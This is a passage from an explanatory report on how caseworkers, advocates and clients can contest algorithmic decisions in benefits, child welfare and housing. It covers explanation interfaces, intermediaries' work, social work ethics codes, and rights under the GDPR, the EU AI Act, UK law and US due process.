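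*Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), the published paper on those interviews, reports that participants became more confident after hearing the explanations but still had trouble finding information and judging how well they understood it. Whether an explanation feels clear to a counsellor is therefore a poor test of whether they have understood it.

The form of an explanation also mattered. In another study, Schmude and colleagues explained the Austrian system to 30 people through text, conversation or interactive controls. Participants welcomed the chance to talk through their thoughts, while those who received text sometimes forgot information or struggled to apply it. People who felt personally affected also tended to respond with empathy and self-reflection more than with detached explanation. This helps explain why counsellors might care about an explanation's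 emotional effect as well as its accuracy.

### What child-welfare workers wanted from their screen

Allegheny's call screeners were also keen on interactive tools. For *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), the team that studied the county's hotline talked with 12 call screeners and supervisors about ten ideas for improving its screening tool. The researchers sketched seven of the ideas, using invented cases or real past ones with identifying details removed. Not every worker saw every idea.

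The most popular idea was to let workers add or remove facts and see how the score changed. All eight workers who considered it expected it to help. They wanted to leave out relatives who no longer had contact with a child, or reduce the effect of events from long ago. One supervisor gave the example of a father who had gone to jail ten years earlier and had since rebuilt his life.

The workers also proposed a safeguard against input manipulation, which the county feared. The case report would show the original and adjusted scores, and the worker would have to explain each change in writing. A supervisor could then check the adjustment. This could turn the informal adjustments that some workers already made into recorded challenges.

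Six of eight workers liked a display that showed the facts the model had used next to relevant facts it had left out. One supervisor thought that seeing irrelevant factors in the score would provide better evidence for overriding it. Workers also wanted to know how much each factor counted and to read the records behind it. When the display showed that a report was the fourth about a mother, one screener immediately asked, "What is in the report?" All four reports could concern the same incident or be retaliation.

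Workers were also willing to learn what they had missed. Six of the seven who saw a design that highlighted factors they might have overlooked found it at least somewhat helpful. This matters because a tool that only helped workers find fault with scores could encourage bad overrides as well as good ones.

Workers disagreed about a design that showed the three past cases most similar to the current one, along with their outcomes. Six of nine thought this would be at least somewhat useful, partly because it could support a recommendation. Others rejected the comparison. One supervisor said, "I'm not dealing with your neighbor." Another worker feared that people would assume similar cases always end the same way, which could entrench past bias.

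The workers also had mixed reactions to displays of uncertainty. Some said they would ignore a probability curve around the score, and one expected to find it confusing. They were more receptive to a warning that a case was unusual, with a list of the reasons. One screener remembered a child with serious behavioural health problems who had received services in another county. The tool lacked those records and gave a low score, but the workers screened the child in. A note about the missing records would have given them a specific reason to distrust the score.

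Four workers also discussed what they would ask a tool that could hold a conversation. One wanted a timeline of the family's earlier scores, to see how they had changed as new information came in. Another wanted to know where the data came from. Both answers would help someone trace a mistake to the record that caused it.

These workers were reacting to ideas, and what they liked may not help them. A plausible list of factors can make a bad score look well founded. Kawakami and colleagues cite experiments, mostly outside social work, in which explanations led people to rely on an algorithm even when it made large errors they might otherwise have noticed.

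### Which tools have workers used on live cases?

The Allegheny score was in daily use when workers discussed these ideas, but the ten designs were not. Other projects had also not gone beyond prototypes and evaluations. Zytek and colleagues built and evaluated Sibyl, a dashboard that shows social workers how a child-welfare model arrives at its predictions. At a workshop held by Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, unemployment consultants in Estonia designed prototype explanation screens for an AI system they already used at work.

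Staff did use one interface in live work. *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (Hutchinson, 2025) describes three group sessions in which staff helped design it. They sketched features and criticised a prototype to prepare it for live use. By a later session, they had used the interface with live client data in their meetings, and the designers planned further changes based on their accounts of what happened.

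Real cases can expose problems that are easy to miss in a workshop, such as a record that takes too long to open during a meeting. Hutchinson's study of how staff use data to make decisions is evidence that workers can help build a tool and use it in their daily work, but it doesn't show that they can get a wrong result changed.

### Conversations that correct a misreading

Chat-based tools could suit counsellors who don't know in advance what they need to ask. Schmude and colleagues found that conversational explanations let people ask questions flexibly. But a person can ask a sensible question, get a correct answer and still misunderstand the explanation they saw first.

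For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Each person saw a chart of the most important inputs, a counterfactual and a curve showing how the score would change as one input varied. They generally understood what each explanation contained, but when they looked for information it didn't contain, they often made a plausible guess without realising they were guessing. For example, some judged how important an input was from the shape of its curve, which doesn't measure importance.

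The same could happen to a counsellor. Suppose a trained model flags a client, and a chart lists address changes as the largest contributor to the score. The counsellor might conclude that removing a duplicate address would clear the flag, but removing it might barely change the score. The counsellor would have to run the model on the corrected record to find out.

More explanations didn't reliably correct people's mistakes, whether they used a dashboard or an ordinary conversational tool. The researchers therefore designed the Explanation Navigator to check whether the explanation on the screen can answer a user's question. If it can't, the program tells the user, explains why the conclusion doesn't follow, and then supplies an explanation that can answer the question. In the counsellor's case, it might warn that the chart can't predict the effect of a correction and then provide a recalculated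 score.

In an online study with 316 people, the Navigator significantly improved their ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation didn't support. It did so for both kinds of explanation tested, the importance chart and the curve. The participants were considering credit applications, so counsellors handling real disputes might benefit more or less. Still, the result supports designing tools that make clear what their explanations cannot show.

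A chatbot could also make up an explanation. In the initial version of their system, Xuan and colleagues reduced this risk by limiting the language model to interpreting the user's question and selecting from a fixed set of explanation methods. A separate program then ran the chosen method on the actual prediction model. This separation would be essential in a welfare dispute, because a counsellor who quotes an invented number in an objection could damage a client's case.

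### Programs that weigh reasons and objections

A more ambitious proposal is *computational argumentation*, in which a program represents a dispute as a set of reasons and objections and works out which ones survive. In our example, the dispute might go like this:

1. The claim deserves a flag because its score is 11.
2. The score is wrong because the file lists one move twice.
3. The two entries are separate moves because they have different dates.
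4. The dates are unreliable because the tenancy agreement shows only one move.

Each argument attacks the one before it. Nothing attacks the fourth, so it stands and defeats the third. The second therefore stands and defeats the first, and the program concludes that the flag should be removed. If the agency later produced evidence that the tenancy agreement was false, that evidence would become a fifth argument and reverse the conclusion.

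This approach could suit a counsellor better than a list of important inputs because it deals with evidence and gives each side something specific to answer. It would also leave a record of objections, whereas Allegheny's screeners often got no reply when they reported a possible fault in a score.

In 2021, Henin and Le Métayer proposed Algocate, a tool that generates evidence for and against a decision by referring to the rules that should govern it. Freiesleben and colleagues consider the basic idea sound but difficult to put into practice, because someone would have to write out all the relevant rules in formal logic and rank the strength of every argument.

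The ranking is likely to be the hardest part in a welfare dispute. If the agency ranks its own database above a tenancy agreement, the fourth argument no longer defeats the third, and the flag stays. The program would apply that ranking consistently, but the counsellor would really be disagreeing with whoever decided that a clerk's entry counts for more than a signed lease.

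## What does it take to contest a decision on a client's behalf?

A counsellor who has the tenancy agreement and has found the duplicate address may still be unable to get the fraud flag removed, because the client is afraid to object or the deadline passed before anyone opened the agency's letter.

The most detailed account of this work covers services that did not yet use algorithms. Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, spoke with 44 people about how applicants follow up on and dispute decisions about housing and land. They chose these services because governments are developing algorithms for similar ones.

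Near Boston, the researchers interviewed six applicants, two case managers, three lawyers and four housing authority staff about public housing, rent vouchers and priority status. Near Chennai in southern India, they met 20 applicants in three villages, mostly in groups, and held three interviews with staff of a non-governmental organisation (NGO) and six with local officials. The village applicants were Irula, an Indigenous people with high rates of poverty and landlessness. They were applying for a *patta*, a free land deed that a family needs before it can build a house, and getting one took years.

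The researchers use the term *intermediaries* for people who help applicants deal with an agency, including case managers, lawyers and NGO workers. They found many of the applicants through intermediaries, so the study probably under-represents people who had nobody to help them. It also didn't compare how often appeals succeed with and without help.

### Noticing the decision in time

Applicants near Boston could wait years for a home. They generally had ten days to answer a letter from the housing authority, which removed people from the list if they missed a request for information. One woman had been checking on her application for about a decade when staff told her that she was no longer on the list and should reapply.

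The authority used certified mail, which requires a signature on delivery, because applicants often changed their phone numbers. But so few people replied to letters warning of a likely denial that a deputy director wondered whether the letters were arriving. Another staff member could make allowances only for applicants whose circumstances she happened to know. She waited a few extra days before sending a denial to someone in a homeless shelter, and used Google Translate for applicants who did not speak English.

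An intermediary can watch for such letters and ask for more time if the client misses one. One case manager said the authority became "kind of flexible" once a lawyer wrote to explain the delay.

A client may not get a letter saying that an algorithm was involved in their case. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer who defends parents at risk of losing their children, told the Associated Press that many people don't know the county uses a child-protection algorithm. An advocate in her position has to ask whether there was a score before contesting it.

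### Trust, consent and the fear of trouble

One applicant near Boston, an immigrant from El Salvador, did not want to appeal when the housing authority denied her priority status, because she didn't like to "stir up trouble" and was grateful to be in the country. Her case manager understood the denial and guided her through an appeal, which she won. Afterwards she still couldn't say why the authority had turned her down, and she said she would not appeal again.

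Her case shows that a client can win without understanding the decision, as long as someone on her side does. But it is unclear how freely she chose to appeal. Another case manager described winning clients over by speaking their language, explaining the options in everyday words and asking a trusted friend to explain the benefits of appealing. A friend may help a frightened client understand her choices, or may just add to the pressure on her.

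*Social Workers' Ethical Responsibilities to Clients*, part of the code of the US National Association of Social Workers (NASW), requires social workers to explain the risks of a service, the reasonable alternatives and the client's right to refuse or withdraw. The British Association of Social Workers (BASW, 2024) also asks its members to acknowledge their own "informal and coercive power". A counsellor should therefore warn a claimant if disputing a fraud flag means handing over bank statements that could reveal another problem. The counsellor also needs the claimant's permission before discussing the case with a friend.

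The Irula applicants had a more concrete reason to be afraid. Residents of one village said their council leader had pushed them down the list for government housing because they hadn't supported him in an election. Many women also hesitated to meet officials alone, and a few said they couldn't speak "well or courageously" like educated people. NGO coordinators, who were Irula themselves, went with them to meetings or organised letters from several families, so that no family had to complain alone.

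A worker should take a client's fear of retaliation seriously even where the law forbids retaliation. The client will have to deal with the agency long after the appeal is over, and she knows better than the worker what she could lose.

### Building a case the agency will accept

Near Chennai, officials sometimes claimed they had never received an application, and some asked for bribes to acknowledge one. The coordinators told families to copy and date everything they submitted. They went back as often as every week or two and asked the official to sign the family's copy each time, as proof that they had followed up. If an official still didn't respond, they could use India's right-to-information law to find out where the application was. They also took applications to the district's most senior official, who received petitions on Mondays and could order a subordinate to deal with them immediately.

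Near Boston, intermediaries spent more of their effort on framing the case. A tenant at risk of losing her home might tell the hearing officer that she was sorry and it wouldn't happen again, thereby accepting the authority's account of what happened. A lawyer would explain that the tenant was in treatment for anxiety and depression, would have another assessment and would ask her doctor about changing her medication. This gives the officer a cause and a plan to put in a decision.

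The lawyers also knew which facts supported a legal defence. A disabled tenant may be entitled to a *reasonable accommodation*, an adjustment to the usual rules, and doesn't have to use that phrase to ask for one. But one lawyer said that staff may not help a tenant who doesn't use the right terms. Intermediaries could also spot demands that had no legal basis. One case manager noticed staff asking a client for information that the state's rules didn't require. That mistake could lead to a denial for an undocumented immigrant who couldn't supply the information.

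The same skill applies when an algorithm has produced the result, because the legal test may be broader than the algorithm's inputs. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* reports on a workshop of officials, technologists, lawyers and people affected by such systems. It gives the example of a disability benefit that legally requires "medical necessity". The workshop's organisers argue that an applicant should be able to prove necessity with facts the automated process leaves out. An advocate who only disputes the score may miss that better argument.

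Clients also needed preparation for the hearing. One lawyer coached them to answer briefly and avoid outbursts, because a hearing officer might assume that the tenant had a reason to lie and the authority did not. One hearing officer said she decided cases on the law and was not swayed by how people came across. Even if she was right about herself, clients with cognitive impairments may misunderstand a question and say no when they mean yes, as a case manager pointed out.

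An advocate can matter even when the client is bound to lose. One woman accepted that she had no legal defence against losing her voucher, but said that with an advocate she would have "at least left with my dignity".

### Acting as a group

When individual requests failed, the Irula coordinators organised sit-ins at the district office. In one case, officials had repeatedly refused a woman a widow's benefit card because her husband had disappeared and she had no death certificate. She went back with others in similar circumstances, the protest attracted the media, and the district's senior official issued the cards immediately. The NGO's lawyer stayed away from sit-ins but could threaten to go to court. In another village, that threat made a council leader set up a water connection that families had been waiting for.

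It is unclear whether the widows' success changed the rule or only created an exception. Near Boston, legal organisations took part in formal consultations and persuaded housing authorities to shorten the period covered by criminal record checks. That change could help applicants who never appealed.

The study includes one dispute about an algorithm, in which a lawyer was preparing a case against a tenant-screening program used by private landlords. The program seemed to reject people for no good reason, including some who had vouchers. Housing organisations helped find people the program had rejected and supported them with their applications. With their help, the lawyer could gather evidence that one rejected tenant could not have supplied alone, by investigating why the program had rejected people, testing which kinds of application it accepted, and finding out whether the company's appeals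 process worked.

Legal aid groups and clients in Arkansas together sued the state's human services department over a scoring tool that sharply cut home-care hours, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). In such cases, the advocate's job includes noticing when several clients have the same problem.

### Accompaniment and its limits

Karusala and colleagues describe the intermediaries' work as *accompaniment*, an idea that Paul Farmer, a physician and anthropologist, developed in community health programmes in Haiti and the United States. It means staying with a person through a difficult process until that person, not the helper, considers the matter finished. It also means learning from the person and dealing with practical obstacles as they arise. By this standard, posting a certified letter is not enough if the applicant never reads it.

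Open-ended help takes a lot of time, and a counsellor who stays with one client for two years may have to turn others away. There were too few housing lawyers near Boston, and most organisations concentrated on people about to lose a home, which left less help for those whose applications the authority had denied. The researchers want more funding and training for intermediaries, but they can't tell from their study how many more clients would win as a result.

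They also caution that introducing algorithms could change people's behaviour and the balance of power. Missed letters and fear of trouble should still be problems, because neither depends on how the agency reached its decision. Relationships with officials may be less useful. For example, getting on well with the department doesn't help an Australian assessor change a home-care level. But an algorithm that applies a fixed rule could also remove some of the obstacles the Irula families faced, such as demands for bribes and punishment for how their village voted, provided officials entered their applications.

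Software might take over part of the intermediary's work. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes AI systems that tell claimants what evidence would strengthen their case, how to appeal and by when. It calls this a partial remedy for people who can't afford a lawyer, and warns that agencies must not use such a system to discourage appeals. A reminder about the ten-day limit could have saved some of the Boston applicants' places. The agency's own software seems less likely to have convinced the woman from El Salvador that an appeal wouldn't cause trouble.

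### What people would want if an algorithm flagged them

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked directly about algorithms. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists, nine with a property in the Netherlands and the rest in five other countries. Their scenario was based on Amsterdam's plan to use a *random forest*, a model that combines many decision trees, to estimate whether a reported home was an illegal holiday rental. Civil servants would then decide whether to investigate. The city had not started using the system by January 2024.

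Each participant read an invented letter, adapted to their own city, that warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They then saw an information sheet about the algorithm, with a list of the factors that had raised their risk.

All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and they couldn't learn this from the list of factors, which showed, for example, that the street code had added 3.87 to the risk and an anonymous report 2.5. One participant asked whether the city was accusing them of breaking the law or only giving a probability, and said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed."

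What participants would contest depended on their situation. Someone with a licence could just show it. Participants questioned the algorithm itself mainly when they imagined they had never rented out the home, since that is hard to prove. Even then, those who knew little about AI mostly didn't want to know how the model worked, because they couldn't see how to use the information.

Participants generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen. Many also wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions for them and would know about similar cases. They thought a group would have a better chance than an individual of challenging the system as a whole, and some suggested comparing cases to find repeated errors. But they didn't think finding the algorithm's mistakes should be their job. One wanted the city's employees to contest the result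 before sending the letter, and a few wanted compensation for the time they would lose to a false accusation.

All the participants had degrees and a home to rent out but still wanted help, so the need for an intermediary isn't limited to people who are poor or don't speak the language. However, the participants were responding to an invented letter, and a few admitted that they wouldn't have read the information sheet outside the interview, so the study is better evidence of what people think they would want than of what they would use. The social counsellors who helped Schmude and colleagues design an interface for contesting fraud flags could fill part of the third party's role if the agency gave them access to the model.

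### When the worker has other loyalties

An independent third party has one advantage over a caseworker, who works for the agency whose decision is in dispute. NASW's *Social Workers' Ethical Responsibilities in Practice Settings* says social workers should generally keep their commitments to employers, but should not let an employer's policies interfere with ethical practice. BASW goes further on complaints, saying its members should help people complain and seek other remedies, and should bring unfair policies to the attention of employers, politicians and the public. Explaining to a client how to challenge the council is therefore part of a British social worker's job.

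The codes offer less support to workers who quietly change the inputs, as some Polish job-centre clerks did. NASW requires accurate records, and BASW asks members to distinguish fact from opinion and record where information came from. A worker who follows these standards has to object openly, even if that is riskier.

Neither code can guarantee that a worker who objects will keep their job, and many call screeners and benefits clerks aren't social workers. NASW's *Highlighted Revisions to the Code of Ethics* shows that the American code also doesn't rank its values when they conflict. It leaves the decision to the social worker's informed judgement and recommends seeking advice. NASW's *Current and Future Actions* gives 18 November 2026 as the date of a vote on amendments to the code, so some of the standards may have changed. NASW-IL, the association's Illinois chapter, reported this year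 that the group revising the code had recommended separate guidance on AI. In a survey of 1,179 social workers, many had called for clearer guidance.

In child protection, a worker's loyalty is divided between members of the same family. Suppose a mother asks her caseworker to dispute a high risk score because the violent partner behind the earlier reports has moved out. As they go through the dates, she mentions that he still stays some nights. This weakens her case, and the caseworker may have to act on it to protect the child.

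NASW's standards require the caseworker to be honest about this conflict, though they can't remove it. A social worker who serves several members of a family should make clear which of them are clients and what each can expect. The worker should also explain the limits of confidentiality as early as possible. The mother could then decide whether to speak to a lawyer first.

In services such as housing, a caseworker may also have several clients who need the same place, and moving one up the list can leave another without a home. NASW treats clients' interests as primary, but it also calls for rationing procedures that are open, fair and consistent. A caseworker can meet both standards by making sure each client's file is complete and leaving the comparison to someone else. Meeting both is much harder for a caseworker who argues that one client should come before another.

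Fear of blame can discourage a worker from contesting a result. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, note that agencies face severe criticism both when they harm children by removing them and when they fail to remove a child who then comes to harm. A worker who argues against a high score may be the obvious person to blame if the child is later hurt, whereas one who followed the score can point to it. Kawakami and colleagues found that Allegheny's screeners worried about being accused of ignoring their tool. A family that wants a high score set aside may therefore have trouble finding a worker at the agency who will help.

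### Inside workers and outside advocates

| | Worker inside the agency | Advocate outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can usually read the file and ask colleagues about it, but may not see the score | Has the client's papers and whatever the agency discloses |
| Power | May be able to correct a record or override the result | Has to persuade the agency, or turn to a tribunal, a court or the press |
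| Independence | Answers to the agency and has duties to other clients | Can take the client's side, but may need to stay on good terms with officials |
| Time | Is often there before the decision, but has a full caseload | Often arrives after the decision and can accept only some cases |

A client does best with both an inside worker and an advocate, because each has something the other lacks. The worker might supply the record and explain which entry looks wrong, then refer the client to an advocate who can argue the case. NASW's rules on conflicts of interest support this arrangement, since they require social workers to tell clients about a conflict and sometimes to refer them to someone else.

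This kind of cooperation helped near Boston, where open communication between housing authorities and local organisations made it easier for case managers to prepare their clients. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary of the same project, suggests using such relationships to teach intermediaries how an algorithm works and give them a say in it. Otherwise, introducing the algorithm could make their work harder. Advocates need to know the inputs to tell which of a client's papers matter, but an agency may resist sharing them if it fears that advocates will help clients manipulate them, as Allegheny feared its own staff would.

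### Can an advocate drown out the client?

A client who gains an advocate may lose control of her own story. The lawyer's account of anxiety and medication is more persuasive than an apology, but the tenant may not want strangers to know her diagnosis or to see her as ill. The woman from El Salvador won her appeal but could not explain its grounds. If agencies respond only to professionals, an advocate's success may even give them less reason to start listening to anyone else. One Boston-area applicant, who volunteered with a legal service, said that in communities of colour "people don't value our voice" and that officials listened once lawyers were involved.

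Accompaniment answers part of this objection, because the client chooses the goal and decides when to stop. The Irula families' lawyer thought legal action should only build on what the community had already done. English law gives the client a similar role. Under the Care Act 2014, some people who need care are entitled to an advocate who doesn't work for the local authority. According to the Department of Health (2015), this advocate helps the person understand the process, express their wishes and make decisions, and challenges the authority's decisions "if the person wishes".

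Staying silent can also harm a client. Without her case manager, the woman from El Salvador would probably not have appealed, and the authority would have heard from no one. That justifies explaining what she stood to lose, perhaps more than once, but not appealing against her will. If she had understood the risks and still refused, a worker who respected her right to decide would have had to leave the denial in place, even with a winning argument.

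The hardest cases involve clients who can't decide for themselves whether to contest a decision, such as a man with advanced dementia whose home help an algorithm has cut. NASW tells social workers to seek permission from an appropriate third party and to make sure, as far as they can, that this person follows the client's wishes and interests. The client's wishes may conflict with his interests. He may always have hated having carers in the house, yet be unable to wash or eat safely without them. An advocate who asks for more hours of help would then be putting his safety ahead of a preference he can no longer explain.

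## What rights to reasons, human review and appeal does the law give?

An advocate who disputes a decision mostly uses rights that belong to the client. The counsellor who found the duplicate address can't demand the woman's file in their own name, but the woman can request it or authorise the counsellor to do so. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she can also authorise a non-profit organisation active in data protection to complain to the regulator or go to court for her. In the United States, people can have a lawyer, relative, friend or other spokesperson represent them at a hearing about Medicaid, the public health insurance that pays for much home care, so a shelter counsellor can speak for a client without being a lawyer.

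Caseworkers have few rights of their own to challenge an algorithm's result. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which requires agencies to give some staff the power to override certain systems.

### Reasons for the decision

The GDPR covers fixed rules as well as trained models. It gives people access to the data an organisation holds about them, whether a person or a computer made the decision. If a computer alone made an important decision, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

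The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this means in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian company had refused a customer because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, had automatically rated her credit too weak. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm had to describe the procedure it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. It could also be appropriate to give her a counterfactual explanation, telling her how far different data would have changed the result.

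Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a complex formula or a detailed list of every step isn't enough either, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the firm used a different score from the one it told the customer, it also had to explain the score it used.

Suppose the woman's benefits agency had stopped her payments automatically because of her fraud score. Under this ruling, the agency should tell her that it counted two missed appointments and two address changes, and how each affected the result. She would find the duplicate address much faster with that explanation than with a general statement that the agency "uses several indicators of risk".

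If an agency or its supplier objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the client may see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that, as a rule, refuse access when a trade secret is at stake. An advocate who is told that the method is confidential can therefore ask the regulator to examine it.

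The AI Act adds a right to an explanation, which applies even if a caseworker signs off on the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person has this right when an agency bases a decision on the output of one of the "high-risk" systems listed in the Act, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the agency to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

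The list of high-risk systems includes systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services. A model that helps decide who gets a disability benefit fits this description well, but a score for choosing which families to investigate fits less well, because an investigation is hard to describe as a benefit.

The Act also covers only AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer how to produce their outputs. It isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so the woman's points formula would probably fall outside it. But a system doesn't have to be a trained model to count as AI, since the 2026 amendments list "symbolic AI and expert systems" among the recognised types. An advocate may therefore have to argue about what kind of program an agency used before getting an explanation under Article 86.

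### When the AI Act's duties apply

The EU postponed many of the Act's duties in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. For benefit systems, the duties on human oversight and on agencies that use high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

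Lawyers could disagree about when the right to an explanation starts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* dates it from 2 August 2026, because Article 86 is in a part of the Act that lawmakers did not postpone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that how far the right applies in practice depends on the timetable for high-risk systems, which starts in December 2027. The first reading fits the Act's wording on dates better. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so an agency could argue for refusing requests made before then.

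An agency that put a system into service before 2 December 2027 has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the system's design.

| | What it requires | New benefit systems | Public-sector systems already in service by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Overseers can understand and override the output | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030, or sooner after a significant design change |
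| Article 26 | Trained overseers with authority, stored logs, and notice to clients | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030, or sooner after a significant design change |
| Article 86 | An explanation for the client on request | 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027, depending on the reading | Open to dispute, but 2 August 2030 at the latest |

For now, an advocate in the EU should base a request on the GDPR and national administrative law, and cite Article 86 of the AI Act as an additional ground.

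### Does a worker's approval remove the client's protection?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based "solely" on automated processing. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, or when a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

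A benefits agency is more likely to rely on a law that authorises the decision. Article 22 then requires that law to include suitable safeguards, but doesn't specify which. The GDPR's introductory recitals say the safeguards should always include human intervention, an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision, but recitals guide interpretation and don't create rights by themselves. An advocate therefore has to read the national statute as well. Freiesleben and colleagues, citing other scholars, note that the GDPR barely explains what the right to contest a decision involves, even where Article 22 grants it directly.

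The word "solely" creates a bigger gap. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that it leaves many automated decisions outside Article 22. If a caseworker formally approves every score, the agency can say that a person decided. But European data protection authorities reject this defence when the person approves scores without really checking them, according to guidance cited in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025).

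The CJEU narrowed the gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, such as the bank, made the actual decisions.

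This left her with nobody to ask, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA said it hadn't made a decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on the German judges' account that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court also wanted to stop companies from avoiding Article 22 by describing the score as mere preparation, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

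This reasoning fits an agency that buys scores from an outside company. It should also help when one department calculates a score and another approves it, although the ruling concerned separate organisations. It is harder to say how strongly a worker has to rely on a score before the score counts as the decision.

Polish job-centre clerks approved nearly all the profiles their software recommended. Poland dropped the scheme before the SCHUFA ruling, but an advocate facing a similar system today could use the ruling to argue that the profile was itself the decision in almost all cases. The agency could reply that clerks checked every profile and usually agreed. The approval rate alone doesn't settle this, because careful clerks would also change very few profiles if the software were nearly always right.

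Better evidence would show what workers can do when they believe a result is wrong. An advocate could ask how many minutes workers have for each case, whether they see the reasons for the score, and whether they need a manager's permission to depart from it. Caseworkers can help by recording the answers in the file. If workers cannot change the result, as with home-care levels in Australia, there would be a very strong case under EU law for treating the decision as solely automated.

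In Douglas County, by contrast, teams discussed each report before looking at the score and seldom changed their minds afterwards. Under European law, a family would struggle to show that the score had determined the decision. That is reasonable if the team really considered the report, but a false record used by both the team and the model could still have harmed the family. Article 22 wouldn't help with that, so the family would have to use its right to correct the record.

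Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the CJEU treats Article 22 as a ban in principle, so if it does apply, it protects clients even if they don't invoke it. The agency must then show that the decision falls under an exception and that the required safeguards exist.

The United Kingdom has loosened this ban. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows organisations to make solely automated significant decisions if they give people information about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits and social care. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a British advocate also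 has to ask what the approving worker actually did.

### What must overseers be able to do?

The AI Act addresses human review by setting requirements for how the system is designed and how the agency staffs its oversight. Under Article 14, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output and watch for automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation.

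The European Commission's *Article 26* requires agencies to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. That would rule out appointing an overseer who isn't allowed to depart from the score. A worker who fears blame for overriding a score could also cite the requirement to a manager.

But the agency chooses the overseers, so it could assign oversight to a small team at headquarters and leave caseworkers with no power to override results. The Act also qualifies overseers' abilities with the words "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for dispute. It doesn't require agencies to protect overseers from criticism over how many results they change, a pressure that Allegheny's screeners described.

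Caseworkers who aren't official overseers now have a weaker claim to training. The original Act required organisations to ensure that staff who use AI had a sufficient understanding of it. Since the European Parliament and Council amended the Act, organisations only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Other duties in Article 26 could help a client indirectly. Agencies must tell people when a listed high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, and must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An appeal can take longer than that, so an advocate should ask the agency early on to preserve the logs. If an agency has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities. Reports of the same fault from several caseworkers could give the agency that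 reason.

### Correcting the client's data

The right to correct personal data applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the GDPR, personal data must be accurate, and people can ask an organisation to correct false data and complete missing data. They can also ask it to restrict the use of a disputed entry while it checks that entry. The woman with the fraud flag could send her tenancy agreement and ask the agency to remove the duplicate address, even if a caseworker had approved the flag.

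The right doesn't expressly require the agency to recalculate the score or restore a payment, so her advocate should request both at the same time. If a mother disputes being rated uncooperative, the agency may reply that the record accurately states the caseworker's opinion. She can ask the agency to add her own statement, but it won't affect the score if the model uses only the rating.

A US law has given people unusually direct protection against automatic data matching since 1988. If a benefits agency compares its records with a federal agency's under a formal matching programme, it generally can't cut someone's payments because of a match alone. It must first verify the information independently, tell the person what it found and give them time to contest it. Under robo-debt, the people who received the letters had to do the checking.

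### A hearing before the benefit stops

The most important American right to contest a benefit decision predates modern algorithms. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York City officials could not stop residents' welfare payments before holding a hearing. Doing so violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedures before the government takes away life, liberty or property. Someone who depends on welfare for food and rent can't wait months for a hearing after the payments stop.

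The court required the state to give recipients timely notice with reasons and a chance to appear in person, present evidence and question witnesses against them. Recipients could bring a lawyer, but the state didn't have to provide one. The person deciding had to be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and explain the decision. These requirements apply whether an official or a computer made the original decision, so the European argument about "solely" automated processing doesn't arise in American law.

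Later rulings made the protection more flexible. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh what the person could lose, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. The Court decided that disability insurance payments could stop before a full hearing. Evidence that an algorithm makes many mistakes can strengthen a client's argument under this test because it helps show the risk of error.

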